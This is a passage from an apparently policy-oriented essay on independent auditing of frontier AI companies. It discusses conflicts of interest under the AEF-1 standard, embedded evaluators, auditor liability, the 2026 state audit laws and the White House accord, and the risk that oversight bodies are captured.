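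The proposal reserves the payment rule for AAL-3, which is odd because paying an auditor from a common fund does not require the years of research that tamper-evident records of computing use may need. Clients can therefore pay their auditors at the only two levels described in the proposal as achievable soon, although it does call for urgent work on other ways to pay. Its many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and AIUC, who know the practical difficulties but whose employers might do some of this work.

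### How far an evaluator can avoid dependence

Rules can cap how much of an evaluator's income comes from one client, but such a cap is hard to apply when the only large clients are six developers. Even an evaluator that earned all its income equally from the six would get about 17% from each, which would break a 15% cap. If other sources supplied 40% of its income, each developer would supply 10%, and the evaluator would comply. Governments, donors and smaller AI companies could provide that other income, though each has interests of its own.

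A cap also ignores access and future jobs. The AI Evaluator Forum, the group of research organisations mentioned earlier, tries to cover these ties in AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. The standard dates from December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the forum, and was one of the first to use the standard, along with METR and SecureBio. Evaluators are therefore writing the rules for their own independence, as many professions do.

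Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes AEF-1 as full of loopholes. AEF-1's employment question covers only staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, which leaves out people who left recently, past consultants and anyone with a job offer. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

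One of Bak-Coleman's examples comes from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. An evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". His point is that this answer was accurate. But he cites METR's disclosures for the example, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks anyway. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts. A conscientious evaluator would take that to cover a job offer, but a less scrupulous one could answer every specific question truthfully and leave the offer out.

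AEF-1 also has a loophole for competitors. It bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. In November 2026, OpenAI named the interpretability company Goodfire as an embedded assessor. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A rival's influence would also be more likely to make an evaluator too harsh than too lenient, so this loophole does little to explain a high pass rate.

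Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 does not address the pressure evaluators face because they need future access, and that it lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The first weakness is more serious, and better disclosure would not fix it. Readers already know that METR needs Anthropic's cooperation, but knowing this does not make METR less dependent. A contract guaranteeing access for several years, whatever the evaluator concluded, would help more.

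Bak-Coleman cites American heart-disease guidelines under which experts with a relevant tie can join a discussion but cannot vote on recommendations the tie affects. An evaluator could similarly let a former OpenAI employee explain how OpenAI works but leave the verdict on OpenAI to others. That would be difficult for small teams, but it would preserve scarce expertise. Bak-Coleman published his critique on 3 December, and the forum does not appear to have replied yet.

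### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team such access and was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Such access during development would at least have given outsiders a chance to notice the Hugging Face incident. As Apollo points out, testing the final model could not have caught it.

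More than 100 people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. It asks companies to:

- use independent evaluators that keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings;
- embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree;
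- allow publication, with time-limited redactions for specified reasons, and direct contact with the board;
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
- give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable work.

The letter is stronger than AEF-1 on competitors because it says no frontier AI company should own or govern an evaluator. Its call for several evaluators is also valuable. If three evaluators each had an independent 40% chance of missing a serious problem, all three would miss it about 6% of the time. Shared methods and friendships would raise that figure.

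However, the letter lets the companies choose their evaluators. Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. American resident inspectors work for the nuclear regulator, so a plant cannot replace them with a friendlier firm. But an AI company can let an embedded evaluator's contract expire without explaining why, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company was retaliating.

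Daily contact may also make evaluators more sympathetic to the people they work beside. Limiting how long each person stays would reduce this risk, but it would also mean repeatedly losing people who have just learned the company's systems. A team that has never worked there could do the back-checks instead.

### Liability and insurance

Making evaluators pay damages for each false pass could deter habitual leniency better than reputation does, but it works less well when the possible harm is far larger than the evaluator's assets. Suppose a false pass creates a 1% chance of a $5 billion accident, an expected harm of $50 million. An evaluator with only $20 million cannot pay more than that, so its expected loss is at most $200,000. If it cared only about money, it could accept that risk for a client that brings in $1 million.

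Full liability might also drive good evaluators away, especially small nonprofits. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. A workable version would protect evaluators whose honest judgements turned out to be wrong, but not those that reported tests they never ran. A court could check from logs whether the tests were run, without deciding how dangerous the model was.

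Some proposals instead give legal benefits to the developer that passes. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes a scheme in which government would set safety standards and licensed organisations would compete to verify compliance. Developers that opted in would gain "legal clarity". This would draw more of them into the scheme, but it would also make a pass more valuable. If developers could choose their verifier, they would then have more reason to look for a lenient one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

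Insurers could demand audits without any such reward. Fortune (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief who now heads an institute that promotes AI audits, expects insurers and large business customers to press for them. But an insurer would probably want strict tests only for losses it had agreed to cover, and a policy capped at $100 million gives it no extra reason to worry about a disaster costing billions.

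### The rules adopted in 2026

Several American states have started to regulate AI audits. The table's information on state laws comes from *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on some of those laws. The last row is only a proposal.

| Measure | What it does | Who chooses the auditor | Who checks the auditor |
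|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires yearly independent audits of frontier developers and sets rules for publishing the results | Apparently the developer | No body named in Transparency Coalition's summary |
| California SB 813 | Has working groups set standards and procedures for verifiers | Apparently the developer | Depends on those standards |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bans audits by anyone not on it | Apparently the client | A state agency keeps the register |
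| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of how to license auditors | No audits required yet | Possibly a future licensing agency |
| White House accord | Companies pledge to hire an outside auditor | The company | No qualifications or independence rules defined |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | Would accredit, assign and fund auditors | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, under government oversight |

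None of the adopted measures appears to have a third party assign auditors or pay them from a pooled fund, so developers will presumably choose and pay their own. Illinois goes furthest because the developers it covers must have an audit every year. The publication rules should also make it harder to hide a bad result. But a developer that disliked this year's auditor could presumably hire a different one next year.

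Removing auditors from California's register for bad work could be a serious sanction. To do that fairly, the state would need evidence such as failed back-checks. A register that anyone can join by filling in a form would not screen auditors for quality.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models describes in broad terms the "appropriate" access that outside evaluators should have. The EU's AI Office has also held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. These discussions matter because a rule that requires an independent evaluator has little effect until someone defines the term.

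Desai points out that the White House accord of 29 September 2026 does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, have since accepted deadlines. Each is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Each also aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by that January date. The pledges are voluntary, and no date is set for finishing the audits.

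A company could therefore keep the December promise by signing a contract with an auditor, even a month before finishing the standards the auditor would presumably use. If those standards were undemanding, an honest auditor could pass the company while revealing little about its safety, as in Lizzeri's model.

Qualified evaluators may have some bargaining power because six companies are looking for auditors under the same deadline. An evaluator could insist on editorial control, guaranteed access and publication of its first findings. But the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, so a company that disliked those terms could hire a less experienced firm.

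### Secrecy and the missing pass mark

Confidential evidence is easier to check than to publish. Financial regulators read auditors' confidential files, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes similar arrangements for AI, including work on company premises and an oversight body that receives unredacted reports. A back-check team could work under the same confidentiality rules as the first evaluator and publish only how many accepted claims it re-tested and how many it found false, for example two out of 29. This would help with cases like METR's November assessment, where Brinsa said the public got "the verdict without the evidence".

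Anthropic removed evidence because it might help other developers move faster. The open letter's limits on redaction would not necessarily have prevented this, because they still allow companies to protect intellectual property, security and public safety, and Anthropic's reason could plausibly fit any of these. An outside arbiter who could see the full text would be a better safeguard than a longer list of permitted reasons.

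The lack of a pass mark is harder to overcome. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not usually make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend are notoriously difficult to build, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

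Outsiders can still check parts of an evaluation, such as whether a company's monitoring covered every internal use of a model, whether staff followed the release procedure, and whether a reported test score can be reproduced. Developers could commit to such claims before an evaluation starts, which would stop them from choosing only the ones that held up.

The final judgement about catastrophic risk is harder to check claim by claim. All 60 supporting claims in a report could be true and the conclusion still wrong, because the model might have an ability that nobody tested. Back-checks can show that an evaluator did honest work, but not that the work was enough. Giving several evaluators the same evidence and publishing how far they disagree would be more useful for the final judgement.

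### When the overseer is weak

Most of these remedies need an overseer to assign evaluators, order back-checks or remove bad auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke accreditation. The PCAOB has recently lost most of its board members and part of its budget, so the model is vulnerable to politics. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions will weaken the independence of federal agencies, yet the clearinghouse it proposes would be under direct government oversight.

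Industry could capture an overseer too. Few people are experts in frontier AI, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. An overseer funded by developers and staffed by their former employees might become lenient without anyone ordering it to. Fixed budgets, long terms for board members and cooling-off periods would reduce the pressure, though strict cooling-off rules would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

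Some safeguards depend less on an overseer's courage. A random draw leaves less room for favouritism than an official's choice, if outsiders can verify the draw. If the overseer must publish every registered evaluation and every back-check result, journalists and researchers can see when the number of checks falls or the checks suddenly stop finding errors. Separate state regulators could also compare their findings, but if every state accepted auditors approved by the most lenient one, developers could use those auditors to avoid stricter oversight.
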